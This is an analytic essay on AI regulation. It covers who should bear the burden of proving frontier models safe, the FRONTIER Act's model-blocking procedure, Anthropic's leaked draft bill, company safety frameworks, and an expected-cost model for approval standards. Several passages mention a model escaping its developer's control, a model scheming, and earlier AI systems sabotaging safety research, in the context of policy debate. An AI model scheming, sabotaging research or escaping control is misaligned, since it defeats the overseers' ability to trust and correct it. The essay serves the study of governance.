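If a model falls short after being verified, the verifier loses its licence unless it can prove that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to search hard, but also a reason to report every fault they can imagine, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

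Only the Secretary of Commerce could block a model, and only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, and must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also take one of several listed forms, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The procedure has four stages:

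1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination that such a risk exists. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model blocked, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
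4. The developer can challenge a final order in court, but the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The government could therefore act quickly on limited evidence, but would need a better case to keep a model offline. If the developer requests a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

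However, the Secretary issues the order, decides the outcome of the hearing and judges whether the evidence is "adequate", which the bill doesn't define. The government formally bears the burden of persuasion, but for the first few weeks it mostly judges its own evidence, much like a developer under the EU code.

Another U.S. House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). If the ability to cause such harm is enough, the government would have much less to prove than under the FRONTIER Act, which requires an imminent risk.

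### Anthropic's leaked draft

Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Amodei had called in June for a legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* combined that call with a warning against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". The draft bill reflects the warning much more than the call.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, only a federal court could block a model, and the Commerce Department would have to bring and argue the case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, with thresholds for deaths and damage much like those in California's law. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, according to Hashim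 (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

Calvin objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The instruction is one-sided, but the court wouldn't ignore that harm altogether, because the department must first show an imminent risk of mass casualties or huge losses. The timing probably matters more. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model can be offline while the two sides argue about it, whereas Anthropic's draft keeps it available until the department persuades a judge.

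Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded to the criticism that this puts too high a burden on the government. He said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compared this to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that mistakes with frontier AI, unlike most workplace dangers, may be impossible to undo. He adds that even workplace law lets a court issue a temporary order before notifying the employer. He wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing its case, subject to a quick challenge in court.

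The department would also have trouble getting evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be an evaluator the developer picked. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Unlike British workplace law, the draft puts the burden of proof on the party with the least access to the evidence.

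Fear of abuse is still a reasonable argument for involving a court early. Hashim describes Anthropic as a company that a "capricious executive branch" has already targeted, and a Secretary who is the only judge of the evidence could block a model to punish its developer. A compromise would let the department block a model for a week or two on limited evidence. After that, the department would need a judge's approval to continue, and the developer would have to hand over its test results. Cimino promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws but offered only further discussion on blocking models. Amodei later accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

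### Company policies

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to making release depend on a safety case. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, once a model reaches a capability level at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards, the company can release it generally only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. Version 3.0 also extended this review to large internal deployments of models that are advanced enough at AI research. The people who write the case bear the burden of persuasion, but they work for the same company as the people who judge it.

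OpenAI has a similar arrangement in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Staff write one report on a dangerous capability and another on the safeguards against it. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, advises on whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly and remain more careful than the rival.

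A company that has doubts about a model's safety can still release it with stronger safeguards. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give novices serious help with weapons such as biological weapons. OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent two months later, although it had no definite evidence that the safeguards were necessary. Both companies took on the burden of showing that their model was incapable of giving such help (an inability argument). When they couldn't meet it, they argued instead that their safeguards would prevent the harm (a control argument).

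Anthropic once made a stronger commitment, describing its Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 2, from October 2024, added a requirement that Anthropic write an "affirmative case" for any model able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The case had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. However, the policy allowed weaker safeguards if another developer went ahead without them.

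The company has since moved from affirmative cases to risk reports. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it said it was not arguing that the risk met a level fixed in advance. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, made regular risk reports the main product. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin complains that this version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't provide enough assurance. That is broadly right. Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has a significant lead over its competitors and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant, but a company in a close race can rarely be sure of such a lead. Amodei defends this change, too, as necessary for flexibility.

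A company can be more candid in a risk report than in an affirmative case, because it doesn't need the report to reach a particular conclusion before releasing a model. But a weak risk report may not have the consequences that an unpersuasive affirmative case is supposed to have. METR found in May that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, but the company's policy didn't require it to stop using the model.

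### Should developers have to prove safety?

People who want developers to bear the burden of proof usually argue first that developers have better access to the evidence. A developer knows how it trained a model and can run any test it likes, whereas an outside evaluator may have a few weeks and limited access. Requiring developers to show safety also gives them a reason to pay for better tests. Supporters often cite medicines, which companies must show are safe and effective before selling them.

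The most common reply is that nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, so requiring proof would amount to a ban. This is a good objection to requiring certainty, but a regulator could set a lower standard of evidence. It is harder to say whether developers could meet any standard strict enough to be worth having.

In January 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that companies would manage to make high-assurance safety cases at less than 20% if, within four years, they built AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. By "high-assurance", he meant roughly that a company would have, over its lifetime, a total risk below 0.25% of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

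Part of Greenblatt's reasoning is about security, because the company would have to stop the most capable states from stealing the model. The rest is about scheming. He thought it perhaps 15% likely that all the available evidence would look favourable, and even then he would see about a 3% chance that the model was scheming. Getting from 3% to 0.25% would take a twelvefold reduction. Outside controls such as monitoring might provide some of it, but he thought there was about a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would be infeasible at an affordable cost. Earlier AI systems could speed up the research, but then the company would need to show that those systems hadn't sabotaged it.

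These figures are one person's judgements, and they depend heavily on his initial estimate of how likely scheming was. He argued that experts who were two to four times more optimistic couldn't confidently rule out scheming either. METR's October finding that Anthropic was far from ruling out misalignment in less capable models fits his forecast.

Greenblatt also doubted that any company unable to make such a case would stop voluntarily. He thought most companies would probably continue even if they believed their work carried a 5% yearly risk of existential catastrophe. In many situations he wouldn't want an unusually careful company to pause, since less careful rivals would continue and the careful company would lose its chance to reduce the risk from them. This is a strong objection to a burden that one company imposes on itself. It is weaker against a law that covers every developer selling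 in the same market, although developers elsewhere could still go ahead.

Others think transparency is a better aim. Disclosure laws don't require anyone to define "safe", and a company that doesn't need to pass a test has less reason to hide its doubts. Greenblatt, too, preferred ordinary risk analysis to safety cases where development would continue either way. He was particularly doubtful about tests that would support a safety case if the results were good but wouldn't change what anyone did if they were bad. The same doubt applies to disclosure, which makes people safer only if somebody with the power to act reads the results and responds.

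### How the costs of errors set the standard

A regulator can mistakenly approve an unsafe model or refuse a safe one. How sure she needs to be before approving a model depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose an unsafe model would cause $98 billion of harm, and refusing a safe one would lose $2 billion of benefits.

| | The model is safe | The model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| She approves it | No loss | $98 billion of harm |
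| She refuses it | $2 billion of lost benefits | No loss |

Write *s* for her confidence that the model is safe, *H* for the harm from approving an unsafe model and *B* for the benefits lost by refusing a safe one. Approval has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *s*) × *H* < *s* × *B*, which means *s* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Here the standard is 98 / 100, or 98%. If she is 96% sure that the model is safe, approving it has an expected cost of $3.92 billion (4% of $98 billion) and refusing it has an expected cost of $1.92 billion (96% of $2 billion). She should refuse, even though the model is very probably safe.

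The same costs imply that a government with the burden of proving danger should have to show only a 2% chance that the model is unsafe. If a court instead required it to show that danger was more likely than not, a model with a 49% chance of being unsafe would stay available, at an expected cost of about $48 billion, compared with about $1 billion for blocking it. A rule that puts the burden on the government can therefore still be cautious if the standard of proof is low enough. Requiring the developer to prove safety can be nearly worthless if the standard is too low.

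Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers compare expected benefits and harms in much the same way. At 96% confidence, the example model would fail that test, but it isn't clear that a 4% chance of disaster would count as an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier might have to report the model as unacceptable even though the Secretary had no power to block it.

The argument about careless rivals changes the costs in the table. Suppose that whenever the regulator refuses a model, a less careful developer takes its customers and causes an extra $3 billion of expected harm. Refusing a safe model then costs $5 billion, and refusing an unsafe one costs $3 billion. The standard falls from 98% to 95%, so she should now approve the model at 96%. The argument can justify a lower standard, but a developer who makes it should have to support the $3 billion figure, since that figure also favours the developer.

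When the potential harm is very large, the required level of confidence is higher than anyone can reliably judge. If an unsafe model would cause $10 trillion of harm, the regulator would need to be 99.98% sure the model is safe. People are often wrong even when they say they are 99% sure, so a reviewer who claims to be 99.98% sure probably can't justify it.

Regulators may also weigh the two errors differently from the public. The victims of an unsafe product are easy to identify, but people rarely know that they would have benefited from one that a regulator refused. Critics say this makes drug regulators too slow to approve useful medicines. An AI regulator could have the same bias, or the opposite one if she expected to work for a developer later. If regulators wrote down how harmful they assumed each error to be before the review, other people could dispute those assumptions.

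A regulator who isn't confident enough to approve a full release can sometimes reduce the harm from being wrong by approving a limited one first. Suppose the developer offers the model only to a small group of vetted users, so that an unsafe model could cause at most $1.8 billion of harm and refusing a safe one would lose $0.2 billion. The standard for the limited release is then 90% confidence that the model is safe, so a regulator who is 96% confident should approve it. The trial would also provide evidence about the wider release, though less about attackers, because the vetting is supposed to keep them out.
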